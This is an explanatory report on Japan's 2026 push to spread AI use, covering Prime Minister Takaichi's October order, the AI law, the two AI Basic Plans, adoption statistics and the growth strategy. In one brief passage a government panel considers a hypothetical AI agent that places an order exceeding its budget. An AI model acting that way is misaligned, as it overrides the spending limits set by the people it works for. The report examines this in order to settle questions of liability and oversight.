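# Japan's plan to spread the use of AI: Prime Minister Takaichi's order of 1 October 2026 and what came of it

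## What was ordered, and the state of AI use in Japan

On 1 October 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave three ministers until the end of the year to plan for much wider use of artificial intelligence in Japan. She asked them for a picture of a society run with trustworthy AI, principles for changing the rules that hinder it, and an action plan to speed up adoption. The prime minister's office (首相官邸) published her words in *日本成長戦略会議* (2026), its record of that day's meeting of the Growth Strategy Council. A second council, set up by the government in October to carry out the order, drew up an interim report and the action plan on 7 December, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (2026).

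Takaichi took office in October 2025 and governs in a coalition of her Liberal Democratic Party and the Japan Innovation Party. In the lower-house election of February 2026, the Liberal Democratic Party won 316 seats and the Japan Innovation Party won 36. She reshuffled her cabinet two weeks before the order and explained the new posts at a press conference, which her office published as *高市内閣総理大臣記者会見* (2026). Toshiharu Furukawa became digital minister, a job that now also covers AI strategy and "AI and digital reform". Ryosei Akazawa stayed on as minister of economy, trade and industry and took a new post for the "social implementation" of AX, or AI transformation. "Social implementation" is a literal translation of the Japanese term for getting a technology into everyday use. Hiroshi Nakatsuka, until then secretary-general of the Japan Innovation Party, took charge of regulatory reform.

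Takaichi addressed the order to Furukawa, who was to work with Akazawa and Nakatsuka. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, convened the new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. At its first meeting on 22 October, recorded in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), Kihara made Furukawa responsible for the overall picture and the principles, and Akazawa for the action plan. He asked for measures that would work quickly.

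On 1 October, Takaichi also called for a growth implementation plan, a separate document with a similar name that was due at the same time as the action plan. It sets out five years of domestic investment across 17 strategic fields, with targets and budgets. The action plan deals only with the adoption of AI.

### The government's vocabulary

AX means redesigning administration, industry and daily life around the use of AI. Under AX, for example, a town hall would pay benefits without requiring an application. Officials would link the records they already hold, and AI would pick out the people who need support. Giving clerks a chatbot to summarise application forms would also be a use of AI, but it would leave the work as it was. Cabinet Office officials presented payment without application to an expert panel in October 2026 as one example of AX, according to the news site 日本時事新聞, in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示*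 (2026).

Trustworthy AI is the government's term for AI whose risks someone has assessed and dealt with. For example, before its nurses rely on a program that drafts their notes, a hospital would want to know whether the program invents symptoms or leaks patient records. Takaichi has linked the term to the state's ability to run such tests. In July 2026, in remarks her office published in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), she called for changes to the AI law of 2025 and for a stronger AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI systems, so that the government could assess high-performance AI.

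Vertical AI is AI built for one field of work. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) explained in *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) that developers take a general model, either train it further on one industry's data and rules or let it look them up as it works, and fit the result into that industry's routine. It gave the example of MUFG Bank and the company Sakana AI, which have developed a tool that helps business loan officers with work from the first analysis of a customer to the draft they circulate for approval.

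Physical AI perceives and acts in the world through robots, vehicles or machines. Some buses in Japan already use it. In slides from December 2025 titled *デジタル行財政改革の今後の取組方針について* (2025), Hisashi Matsumoto, then the minister for digital administrative and fiscal reform, counted nine places where vehicles drove themselves within a limited area.

An AI agent works through the steps toward a goal by itself, while a chatbot waits for the next instruction. An agent asked to restock an office might place an order that exceeds the budget. On 24 November, a government panel took up the question of who is responsible for the resulting contract, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026).

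### The labour shortage behind the order

Takaichi gave the shortage of workers as the reason for Akazawa's new post. She wanted AI to spread faster in medicine, care, transport and construction, and among small firms.

Japan is in a hurry because its working-age population is shrinking. It had about 74.21 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2022. Using projections from the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, Matsumoto put the number for 2050 at about 55.40 million, a fall of 18.81 million, or a quarter. If people up to 74 are included, the fall is still 23%, because the group aged 65 to 74 shrinks as well.

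Meanwhile the share of older people rises from about 29% to about 37%, which increases the demand for care. Japan's prefectures expect to need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than they had in 2022. In transport, Matsumoto's slides project a shortage of 998,000 drivers and machine operators by 2040. Local governments would be short about 185,000 staff in 2045, or 22% of the staff they need.

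Such projections depend on how many people each task takes, which can change. Matsumoto cited one nursing home operator that uses digital technology to manage with one staff member for every 2.8 residents, compared with a national average of one for every 2.0. The example shows why the government looks to technology for part of the missing workforce, but it is weak evidence of how many staff AI would save across the country, because it covers a single operator and the technology includes sensors and other equipment as well as AI.

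### How many people and firms use AI

The newest official figures come from the annual white paper on information and communications by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). The ministry released it on 24 July 2026, according to the news service MLex in *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026). The ministry surveyed individuals and firms in four countries, and reported the results for individuals in *個人におけるAI利用* (2026) and for firms in *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026).

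| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15–69 who have ever used generative AI | 58.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| The same, from age 20 | 52.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% | 93.1% |
| Previous survey, from age 20 | 26.7% | 68.8% | 59.2% | 81.2% |
| Firms using generative AI for at least one task | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 98.1% |
| Previous survey of firms | 55.2% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 95.8% |

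The figure of 58.8% slightly overstates the use of generative AI in Japan. According to the notes on method in *国内外における最新の情報通信技術の研究開発及びデジタル活用の動向に関する調査研究* (2026), the ministry surveyed members of online panels in January and February 2026, with 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries. It took equal numbers from every age group, which overrepresents teenagers because their group spans five years and the others ten. Among Japanese aged 15 to 19, 91.7% had used generative AI, compared with 33.5% of those in their sixties. Teenagers were also new to the survey this time.

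Without them, the Japanese share is 52.2%. The matching numbers for the other three countries in the table come from the ministry's figures by age group. On this basis, the gap with the United States is 22 points instead of 17. Japan's use still almost doubled in a year, and no other country in the survey gained as much.

The "ever used" figure includes people who have tried generative AI only once. Only about 30% of Japanese users use it almost every day, compared with more than 40% in each of the other countries. The "ever used" figure still looks about right, because a separate survey for the Consumer Commission, an advisory body attached to the Cabinet Office, found that 55% of people aged ten and over use generative AI, according to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026).

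Microsoft's estimates also put Japan behind the United States, but they cast doubt on China's lead. Microsoft estimates the share of a country's whole population that uses generative AI, and its figures for early 2026 were 22.5% for Japan, 31.3% for the United States and 16.4% for China. China, which ranks first of the three on the other measure, ranks last on this one. The Cabinet Office cited Microsoft's estimates in its July slides next to figures from the ministry's earlier white papers, so the old numbers of 26.7% for individuals and 55.2% for firms still appear in documents from 2026.

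Japanese firms seem to have nearly caught up with those in the other countries in using AI, but the sample leaves out the firms least likely to use it. The ministry surveyed managers at firms with at least ten employees that had begun to digitalise by 2025. Of the 515 managers in Japan, 353 worked for large firms. The ministry then excluded everyone who did not know their firm's policy on AI, which removed 7.4% of respondents in Japan and 0.3% in each of the other countries. If none of the firms excluded in Japan used AI, the share of Japanese firms using it would be about 80%.

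The same survey also comes close to measuring AX, because the ministry asked whether firms had rebuilt their work processes around AI. Between 5.6% and 11.9% of Japanese respondents said they had, depending on the kind of work. The most common use of AI was help with minutes and emails, at around 70% of firms. When the ministry asked what effects AI might have, 61.6% named greater efficiency and only 26.8% named relief from staff shortages, the effect the government most wants.

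### The industries furthest behind

Workers report a much lower rate of generative AI adoption than managers do. In July 2025 the research firm InfoCom Research (情報通信総合研究所) asked 96,156 workers across Japan about generative AI. The Cabinet Office counted all those whose workplace had introduced it throughout, in some departments, for those who wanted it, or on trial. 日本時事新聞 reported that Cabinet Office officials showed the result to the expert panel on 26 October 2026.

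| Industry | Workers whose workplace uses or is testing generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Medicine, care and welfare | 8.9% |

These rates are consistent with the ministry's 86.4%, because InfoCom Research asked half a year earlier and did not limit its survey to firms that had gone digital, and a respondent such as a nurse may well not know what the hospital's accounts office uses. The order of the industries matters more than the exact rates, and the three lowest are the ones Takaichi named when she created Akazawa's post.

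The officials also took the table as evidence that some Japanese industries lag behind other countries, but the survey covered only Japan. It can show that Japanese hospitals are behind Japanese banks, but not how they compare with German hospitals. The officials' slides contained one international comparison, which used an index based on anonymised records of how people use Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic. In February 2026 Japanese use was above the world average in computing and office occupations and below it in construction and engineering, transport and food service. That fits the pattern, although the slides included a warning that the index does not directly measure AI adoption in general.

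### What keeps firms from using AI

Japanese firms worry most about leaks of internal information, which 46.4% named as a risk of generative AI in the ministry's survey. Inaccurate output followed at 35.3%, and infringement of copyright and similar rights at 31.3%. The ministry asked firms which risks concerned them, and a firm can worry about a risk and still use AI. Chinese firms use AI more than Japanese firms do, yet 42.7% of them fear leaks and 52.1% fear inaccurate output, so worry alone cannot account for the difference in use between the two countries.

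How firms organise their use of AI looks like a better explanation. Among firms that do not ban generative AI, 27.0% in Japan had no organised effort to change their work with it, against 1.4% in the United States, 2.6% in China and 4.9% in Germany. Among small and medium-sized Japanese firms the share was 45.6%. Japanese firms were also less likely to have trained AI on company data or built a database for it to consult, at 24.5% against more than half in each of the other countries.

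Individuals give a similar answer. Of the Japanese who had never used a text-generating service, 42.4% told the ministry they did not need one, compared with 47.7% in the United States, 50.9% in Germany and 24.7% in China. But 38.8% said they did not know how to use one, roughly twice the American and German shares. Only 10.4% mentioned leaks or safety.

Small firms' spending on AI shows a similar pattern. Konishi and Kubo (2026), in *生成AI導入初期における中小企業の利用行動*, used records from a cloud accounting service to track payments for generative AI from 2022 to 2025. Small firms in different industries began paying at about the same time. How far use then spread depended mainly on the industry and on the digital tools its firms already had. The records don't cover free services or firms that keep their books some other way, so they probably leave out many of the least digital businesses. Even so, the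 findings suggest that a care home with paper records would need to digitise them before AI could be of much use to it.

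## May 2025 to July 2026: the AI law and two national AI plans

Takaichi's order built on a law parliament passed in May 2025 and on two national plans the government drew up under it. The AI law, in full the Act on the promotion of research, development and use of AI-related technologies, is short and mild. On its page about the law, the Cabinet Office says the law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were uneasy about the risks. The government promulgated the law on 4 June 2025 and brought the last parts into force on 1 September.

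### How the AI law works

Under the law, the state makes AI policy for the whole country and local governments make it for their own areas. Universities and other research bodies should develop the technology and spread what they learn. Companies that sell AI products or use AI in their business should try to use it to become more efficient, and they must cooperate with the state's measures. Citizens should try to learn about AI. A Cabinet Office paper on the bill discussed each of these groups in January 2025. It was written for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to parliament.

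The law also created the AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and every minister is a member. The headquarters prepares the AI Basic Plan, and the cabinet approves it. An expert panel under Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, advises on the plan. The law also requires the state to issue guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. The headquarters adopted these guidelines on 19 December 2025.

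Under Article 16 of the AI law, the state analyses cases in which the misuse of AI has violated people's rights, works out countermeasures, and gives the companies concerned guidance, advice or information. But the law has no penalties. If pupils used an image generator to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and the company behind it ignored the state's advice, the state could not use this law to fine the company or order the generator offline. The victims and the police would have to turn to other laws, such as those on defamation or obscenity.

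### Light rules and their critics

The makers of the law wanted to avoid rules that would slow AI down in a country that was already behind. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses, puts strict requirements on risky ones and provides for fines.

Business largely supported the Japanese approach. According to the minutes of the expert panel's meeting on 4 November 2025, Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation. She preferred technical safeguards to rules where the safeguards could reduce a risk, and she feared that duties found only in Japan would raise costs for firms that sell abroad. The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA, 2026) similarly argued in its comments on the second plan that guidelines and technical measures suit such a fast-changing technology better than rigid law.

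Others on the panel accepted the light approach but doubted that it would work on its own. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, wanted the government to check whether companies follow the guidelines, and to ask for progress reports from those whose AI strongly affects people's lives. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo suggested rewarding companies that manage AI well, much as some investors favour firms with good environmental and social records. Ikegai's point is hard to rebut, because a law without penalties depends on the goodwill of companies. If nobody checks, the government won't know which companies are failing to follow the guidelines.

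In comments from November 2025, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (日本新聞協会) called new legislation urgent. It wrote that its members had repeatedly asked AI companies to get permission before using news articles, without success. Many people now read an AI-written answer and never visit the newspaper's site, so the paper loses the income that pays for reporting. The association also wrote that the outline of the first AI Basic Plan focused heavily on use and development and too little on risks and intellectual property.

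### The first plan and its early revision

The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In the plan's slogan, the government promised to revive Japan through trustworthy AI. The goal was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government hoped AI would help with a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages.

The plan had the same four parts as its successor: use, development, governance and continuing social change. Use came first because the government expected the rest to follow from it. People who use AI produce data and run into problems, and developers can use the data to solve those problems. The state wanted to set an example with GENAI (源内), a generative AI system for civil servants. By July 2026 the government counted 180,000 staff in the programme. The Digital Agency, which runs GENAI, had told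 the panel in November that it would add tools for drafting answers to parliamentary questions and for examining licence applications.

The panel had argued at length about whether the first plan should contain numbers. Masaya Mori, head of AI at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, proposed targets such as making 90% of working documents readable for AI within two years. Ema feared that offices would install AI just to meet a usage target, and preferred to count the practical examples that organisations share with each other. The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka pointed out that the outline had no investment figures, and thought that stating an amount and a period would make it more credible.

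Takaichi took up that last point on 19 December, four days before the cabinet approved the first plan, when she told Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, to expand the plan by the following summer. She asked for investment targets, changes to rules and institutions, training and a data strategy, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026. Working groups met on these subjects in February and March.

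Jiji Press gave a different reason in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), reporting that the government had reviewed the plan after only about six months because of rapid advances in AI. The two accounts are compatible. The Cabinet Office wrote in its call for comments that it had begun work on the next plan straight after the first, to keep up with the technology. A revision was therefore due in the summer of 2026 in any case, and the advances of those months largely determined its contents.

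AI agents had spread quickly, and the government now had to consider software that carries out a whole job instead of just helping someone write about it. Models had also become good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. According to Jiji Press, officials had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they wrote about the growing risk of cyberattacks.

### The governing party's white paper

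While the ministries worked on the revision, the Liberal Democratic Party wrote its own proposals. The Japanese original is dated 19 May 2026, a month before the government published its draft. The English edition, *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), called for AX across the whole country.

The party's case rested on three changes in its thinking. It no longer made a Japanese-built general model the top priority, and wanted Japan to keep control over the AI it depends on, wherever that AI comes from. It wanted people to ask what only humans can do, including which decisions they must take responsibility for. It also wanted to replace the debate over whether to regulate more or less with what it called "designing trust".

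Much of this reappeared in July, as a comparison with the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) shows.

| The party's white paper, May 2026 | The government's second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open "AI sovereignty", without excessive dependence on one country or company | The same term and the same limit on dependence |
| Trust through regulation, technology and literacy | Trust through institutions, technology and the management of organisations, including literacy |
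| "Government AX": rebuild procedures, data and staffing around AI | Rebuild government operations and organisations around AI |
| Stronger coordination across ministries | A coordinating team in the Cabinet Secretariat and a reorganised council |
| Retraining and a stronger safety net for people who lose work | Retraining and studies of the effect on jobs, but no stronger safety net |
| Review of liability, tax and social security for a society with AI agents | Further study of liability, but nothing comparable on tax or social security |

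The party can claim a good deal of credit for AI sovereignty and for the three-part approach to trust, where the wording is close, but less for vertical and physical AI. The economy ministry was already supporting models for single fields in November 2025, and the government had adopted a strategy for AI robots on 26 March 2026. The outline of the first plan already included the idea that people need to strengthen their human abilities. Since the party and the ministries worked on their texts during the same spring, the party may also have borrowed some ideas from the ministries.

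The party wrote that AX would bring unemployment, job changes and wider gaps between regions, and that AX could not succeed unless the state prepared for these problems. The government acknowledged the risk to jobs in its plan but put off most of its response until it had studied the effects.

### "Japan AX": the second plan

The AI Strategy Headquarters approved a draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026, under the slogan "Japan AX: stronger and more prosperous". The draft has 80 numbered measures, including two repeats, with 18 on use, 26 on development, 17 on governance and 19 on continuing social change.

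The government justified its push for wider AI use by claiming that Japan's gap with other countries had widened up to 2025. The communications ministry's survey, published two weeks after the draft, showed the gap in personal use closing. This weakens the government's justification, but the labour shortage remains a reason for wider use.

Under the plan, the government will bring AI agents into GENAI and write rules for agents in public offices. It will also publish the system's source code, so that towns can build on it without paying for a system of their own. Small and medium-sized firms can get subsidies and advisers who help them change their work. This seems well aimed, since smaller firms most often lack an organised effort to do so. The government also encourages workplaces to start with the data they have before they put it all in order, which would help, for example, a builder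 with thousands of unsorted site photographs.

The plan also met some of its sharpest opposition over data. A change to the personal information law lets organisations pass on personal data without the person's consent if the recipient uses it only for statistics, or for AI development that counts as statistical use. One member of the public wrote that this could make people subjects of an experiment they had never agreed to. In reply to a similar objection, the Cabinet Office said that the results must not be traceable to individuals and that nobody may pass on names unnecessarily. Unlike the AI law, the amended law provides for financial penalties.

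**Development** includes data centres, electricity, chips, a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku and better Japanese-language data. Sovereignty here means that the government wants to be able to run several models and switch between them, so that no single supplier can halt a ministry or a power grid. It doesn't require Japan to make everything itself. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, described this to the panel as a form of deterrence, according to the minutes of 26 June. If Japan can easily turn to another model, a foreign government has little to gain by cutting it off from one.

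The section on **governance** starts from Article 16 of the AI law, which the government wants to use more quickly. The government also promises to revise the law and strengthen the AI Safety Institute. Under a programme called Project YATA-Shield, officials will use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems and warn operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for attacks. The government will add public advice centres for people harmed by AI. Japan also wants to host an international AI summit soon.

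**Continuing social change** covers work, schools, creative rights and liability. The government will write guidance on the unauthorised imitation of voices, which worries actors in particular, and consider whether it also needs new legislation. It will revise its guidelines on generative AI in schools and study how AI replaces and complements workers.

It also has to settle how closely people should watch AI agents. In a footnote, the government distinguishes between a person who takes part in the task, a person who designs and monitors the process, and a person who keeps control of decisions and uses AI as a tool. The footnote gives no examples, but a hospital might want a doctor to approve every prescription that an agent prepares, and only a weekly check of the agent that orders bandages. Several commenters asked which kind of oversight a company needs for which risk, and the Cabinet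 Office said it would consider the question in later guidelines.

### Vertical AI, physical AI and the administration

The government sees vertical and physical AI as the areas where Japan can win. It doesn't expect to beat American and Chinese companies at building general models, but it believes Japanese workplaces hold knowledge those companies lack, much of it unwritten. In a shipyard, for example, an experienced worker may know by eye where to heat a steel plate so that it bends to the shape of a hull. A vertical AI that helped plan and record the work could collect that knowledge as data, and a robot could later use the data to bend plates itself. The plan names shipbuilding and materials as industries rich in such knowledge.

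On 10 July Takaichi named three kinds of field for vertical AI, according to the prime minister's office. The first includes fields such as AI robotics that can renew Japan's industry and help it compete abroad. In the second, AI can lighten the work and ease the labour shortage. The third covers strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity. The government picked 19 fields, including drug development and police work, for intensive support, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026). Each field is to have its own strategy, while training, record-keeping tools and shared data systems should serve several fields at once.

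The experts liked how the draft strategy sorted the fields but expected problems in carrying it out. Yosuke Okada, head of the AI company ABEJA, asked who would be responsible for putting it into practice in each field. Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan warned that a system fitted tightly to one industry can leave its users stuck with one supplier. He also worried that staff would trust the system's judgements too readily. Ema thought the strategy favoured economic gain, and wanted fairness and human rights to count for more in care and public services.

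Takaichi asked Akazawa to set up a domestic base for developing physical AI. This mainly means building models in Japan that can control many kinds of robot, and supporting robot makers and their supplies of motors, gears, sensors and batteries. She also wanted subsidies for firms that buy the robots, and a world-class AI robotics centre. Japan already has good industrial robots and precision parts, but the Liberal Democratic Party says it is weak in the data that robots learn from. Companies keep their own data in different formats, and worry that sharing it would break privacy law or give away trade secrets.

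The government expects public and private investment up to fiscal year 2040 to reach 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI, mainly robots, and 68 trillion yen for the chips behind such systems. These sums are part of a total of more than 370 trillion yen for all strategic fields. They are expectations, not budgets, and companies would have to supply some of the money. Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, told the panel that the planned budget was large but would only be enough to sow seeds. He said a single company working on self-driving cars may need trillions of yen over ten years.

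Takaichi promised to start with the administration itself. Besides setting an example, the state can be the first customer that a young AI company needs, for instance by buying a good tool for reading permit applications. When ministries buy AI, they can also insist on safety and openness, which may influence what other buyers ask for. But public administration trailed finance and manufacturing in InfoCom Research's survey, so the state had to catch up before it could serve as a model.

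### Five days of comments and the cabinet's approval

The public had five days, from 19 to 23 June, to comment on the draft. According to its summaries for 2026 and 2025, the Cabinet Office received 8,774 comments, compared with 603 on the outline of the first plan. Organisations sent 153 of the 8,774. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of the rest, and he urged the government to find a defence against such comments. The total is therefore a poor measure of public opinion, although the individual arguments still deserve an answer.

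The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *Submitted Comments on the "AI Basic Plan (Draft)"* (2026) that less than a week was not enough for industry to respond. The newspaper publishers had made the same complaint in November. The Cabinet Office admitted the period was short, said the timetable had required it, and offered to talk to companies separately.

The comments led to few changes in the draft. The Cabinet Office published 24 representative comments with its replies, and announced a change to the text in only one reply. It had translated "agentic AI" with a Japanese phrase meaning "autonomously acting AI". A commenter objected that this sounded as if people would leave all decisions to the machine, and the office switched to a term closer to "agent-type AI". It replied to most of the other comments that it would bear the point in mind or that the draft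 already covered it.

One person asked what "trustworthy AI" meant. The Cabinet Office gave the usual definition and added only that the concrete form of trustworthy AI would change with the technology and the risks society accepts, which gives a hospital no test for choosing between two products.

The slogan was added late and isn't on the title pages of the 19 June draft or the version for the expert panel a week later. The cabinet approved the plan on Tuesday 14 July, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) and MLex's report, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). In the 10 July version, the passage on personal data still began with the condition that the bill pass, but the final text four days later referred to an enacted law.

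### What the second plan left undone

Each of the three things Takaichi ordered in October fills a gap in this plan. She had named the first gap herself on 10 July, when she said the government would speed up its work on a concrete picture of a society driven by trustworthy AI. The plan contains a promise to design such a society, but no description of how a clinic, a building site or a tax office would work in it.

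The government also promised to review rules in all ministries at the same time, but did not say how it would decide which ones to change. In June the regulatory reform office was still taking up problems one at a time. It was examining whether AI legal services conflict with the law on lawyers, whether AI job interviews fall under the rules for employment agencies, and how fire safety rules should apply to the large batteries in data centres. Common principles could save officials from having to start from scratch on each case.

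Third, the plan had no timetable. It lists the ministries responsible for each of the 80 measures, but no measure has a deadline or a numerical target. The headquarters is to track progress with "appropriate benchmarks", which the government had yet to choose. A commenter pointed out that nobody can evaluate a plan without knowing what to measure, and that one revision a year is slow for a technology that changes within months. Matsuo asked a working group to spend the summer on ways to show the progress of AX.

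On 7 July Kihara announced that the council for digital administrative and fiscal reform would become the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, responsible for AX and for changing the rules, according to the prime minister's office. Its staff would move to the Digital Agency.

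## 1 October 2026: the order and the growth strategy behind it

Takaichi gave the order in two sentences of a longer speech about investment. The Growth Strategy Council had met for the eighth time, mainly to discuss the growth implementation plan, and at the end she told her ministers what she wanted from them by the close of the year. In the official text from the prime minister's office, she called the adoption of high-performance AI indispensable to Japan's growth strategy. She then asked Furukawa, together with Akazawa and Nakatsuka, for three things:

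1. a concrete picture of AX, with trustworthy AI driving the whole of society
2. principles for reforming rules and institutions to suit AX
3. an action plan to speed up adoption

Takaichi set no budget or targets for this work, and she did not define trustworthy AI or say which rules the principles should cover. The ministers could have met the order with either a few pages of general aims or a detailed timetable for every ministry.

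Takaichi's reason for the order concerned high-performance AI, but she asked the ministers to describe a society that would run on trustworthy AI. A high-performance model isn't necessarily trustworthy, since it can be very good at writing software and still leak what its users type into it. In July, according to the prime minister's office, Takaichi had said that high-performance AI could help solve Japan's problems but also raised new risks, such as cyberattacks. The ministers therefore had to plan for powerful AI and also explain how people would know they could rely on it.

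### Where the word "accelerator" comes from

Some press reports say Takaichi called AI an "accelerator" of economic growth on 1 October. The Chinese news site Guancha used the word two days later in its headline, *高市要拿AI当日本经济“加速器”* (2026). The article attributed the description to unnamed Japanese media, then in the next paragraph quoted the official text, which uses the word "indispensable" instead.

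The word "accelerator" does not appear in the official text, though Takaichi spoke five times of accelerating something, including legal preparations, investment and the adoption of AI. She came closest to the press version when she said that, to accelerate investment, Japan had to supply its strategic industries smoothly with what they need, including AI. A reporter could have shortened that to "accelerator", but "indispensable" is the safer quotation.

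Calling AI indispensable means that the strategy fails without it, while calling it an accelerator means that more AI makes the economy grow faster. A car factory can't run without electricity, but if it already has enough, doubling the supply won't make it build more cars. Takaichi's wording commits her only to the first claim, and whether wider use of AI would raise growth is a separate question.

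### AI beside workers, money and electricity

Takaichi wants to start a cycle in which companies invest, wages rise and people spend more, which gives companies a reason to invest again. She told the council that Japan was at a point where its economic improvement could either fade or last. As evidence of the improvement, her policy speech of 5 October cited three years of pay rises above 5% in the spring wage talks and a record 128 trillion yen of private capital investment in fiscal year 2025, according to the prime minister's office. But she had admitted on 1 October that steady growth in real wages (wages after inflation) would take time.

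Takaichi aims to raise the potential growth rate, the pace at which the economy can keep growing with the workers, equipment and technology it has. According to the prime minister's office, she said in June that Japan matched other countries in technical innovation and labour efficiency but lacked domestic investment. She blamed excessive austerity and a habit of paying for projects through supplementary budgets, which the government draws up during the year and companies can't predict.

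Building a factory takes more than money. On 1 October Takaichi said strategic industries must be able to obtain workers, funds, electricity, AI and management resources. She ordered a package of measures by the end of the year to address the labour shortage in construction, faster work on funding and electricity, and the three documents on AI.

On 6 November, the memory-chip maker Kioxia gave the council an example of such shortages. As 日本時事新聞 reported in *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示* (2026), Kioxia plans to invest about 5 trillion yen in two factory sites by 2032, including its partner's share. The third building at its Kitakami site costs about 1.7 times as much as the second and takes about 1.5 times as long to build. Kioxia also put the price of electricity in South Korea at 60% of the Japanese price. It asked for subsidies, tax support, help with construction costs, and cheap, reliable power.

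Construction is the clearest example of why AI is on the list of supplies. If AI helped a building firm plan its sites and do its paperwork with fewer people, the firm could finish a chip factory sooner. Guancha reported that at a ceremony for start-ups on 25 September, Takaichi also named AI and chips, including physical AI, among the strategic industries where she wanted more domestic investment. Companies that use AI need different kinds of help from those that develop it. The order of 1 October mainly concerns users, while most of the AI money in the growth strategy is for developers and manufacturers.

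By 6 November Takaichi had listed AX, construction capacity, funding for growing industries and power infrastructure as four immediate problems. She asked ministers to work with companies on measures that would take effect quickly, according to the prime minister's office.

### Seventeen fields and 370 trillion yen

The government had been working on the growth strategy for almost a year when Takaichi gave the order. Its headquarters for the strategy first met on 4 November 2025 (Prime minister's office, *Headquarters for Japan's Growth Strategy*, 2025). In February 2026 Takaichi told parliament that Japan should not hesitate to spend what growth required, and promised companies and local governments more predictable budgets (published in English as *Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 221st Session of the Diet*).

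The strategy covers 17 fields, including AI and chips, shipbuilding, drug development, quantum technology, and games and anime. The government chose 62 products and technologies within these fields and drew up investment roadmaps for them. Working groups with 186 members from universities, companies and elsewhere met 54 times to prepare the roadmaps. On 24 June Takaichi announced that public and private investment in the 62 products and technologies could exceed 370 trillion yen by 2040.

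The Star, in *Takaichi unveils US$2.3 trillion spending plan* (2026), put spending on AI and chips at 101.6 trillion yen, about 27% of the total, over the 14 years to March 2041. That amount is the sum of the government's figures for vertical AI, physical AI and the chips behind such systems. Chips account for two-thirds of it, and AI alone makes up about 9% of the total plan.

Takaichi's remarks put expected investment in chips and physical AI together at 78.5 trillion yen. News On Japan, in *Takaichi Government Targets 370 Trillion Yen Investment Push* (2026), described that sum only as investment in chips.

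Spread evenly over 14 years, 370 trillion yen is about 26 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of what private companies invested in fiscal year 2025. But companies would have made some of these investments without the strategy, so the total doesn't measure how much the strategy adds. *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) reports that Takaichi hopes state-backed investment will lift private spending. A subsidy would be good value for the state if it persuaded a company to build a factory in Japan instead of abroad, but not if the company had already chosen Japan.

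Critics of Japan's earlier industrial policies had asked whether officials could judge which industries would succeed. Takaichi addressed this concern in remarks from the prime minister's office when the government completed the strategy on 21 July, saying that this time industry and universities had worked out the policy with the government. Companies know their markets better than officials, but they also have an interest in large subsidies for their own products, so their help in writing the roadmaps only partly answers the critics.

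### The growth implementation plan and its 16 priorities

The growth implementation plan turns the strategy into commitments for the five years to about 2030. On 1 October, Takaichi asked for the plan to include the effects the government expects, as well as targets and budgets. She put Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for the growth strategy, in charge of choosing the plan's priorities.

Kiuchi's officials showed the council an outline on 6 November. 日本時事新聞 reported that the plan would contain investment amounts for the 17 fields, measures for eight problems that affect all of them, and projects with multi-year budgets. The problems include training, start-ups, wages and cybersecurity. The officials wanted each item to state who would do what by when. They also promised to set targets in advance, check progress regularly and compare it with what competitors were doing.

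The officials divided the 62 products and technologies into groups and marked 16 as priorities. They mainly chose those expected to have large effects on the economy up to 2040 or on economic security, meaning Japan's ability to withstand pressure applied through trade and supplies.

| Group | Priorities closely tied to AI | Other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of income today | Vertical AI; chips for physical AI systems; cloud services and data centres, together with batteries | Technology with both civilian and military uses; new medicines; advanced medical devices; games and anime |
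| Future sources of income | Physical AI; self-driving technology | Optical networks; new wireless networks; quantum computing; new solar cells; plant factories and fish farms on land |
| Economic security | None | Next-generation ships; processing of critical minerals |

Counting vertical AI among today's sources of income seems optimistic, since in July the government was still writing strategies for its 19 fields. Perhaps the officials meant that companies can already sell such tools, as Sakana AI does with its tool for bank loans. The officials noted that the groups overlap and that they had kept the division simple for clarity.

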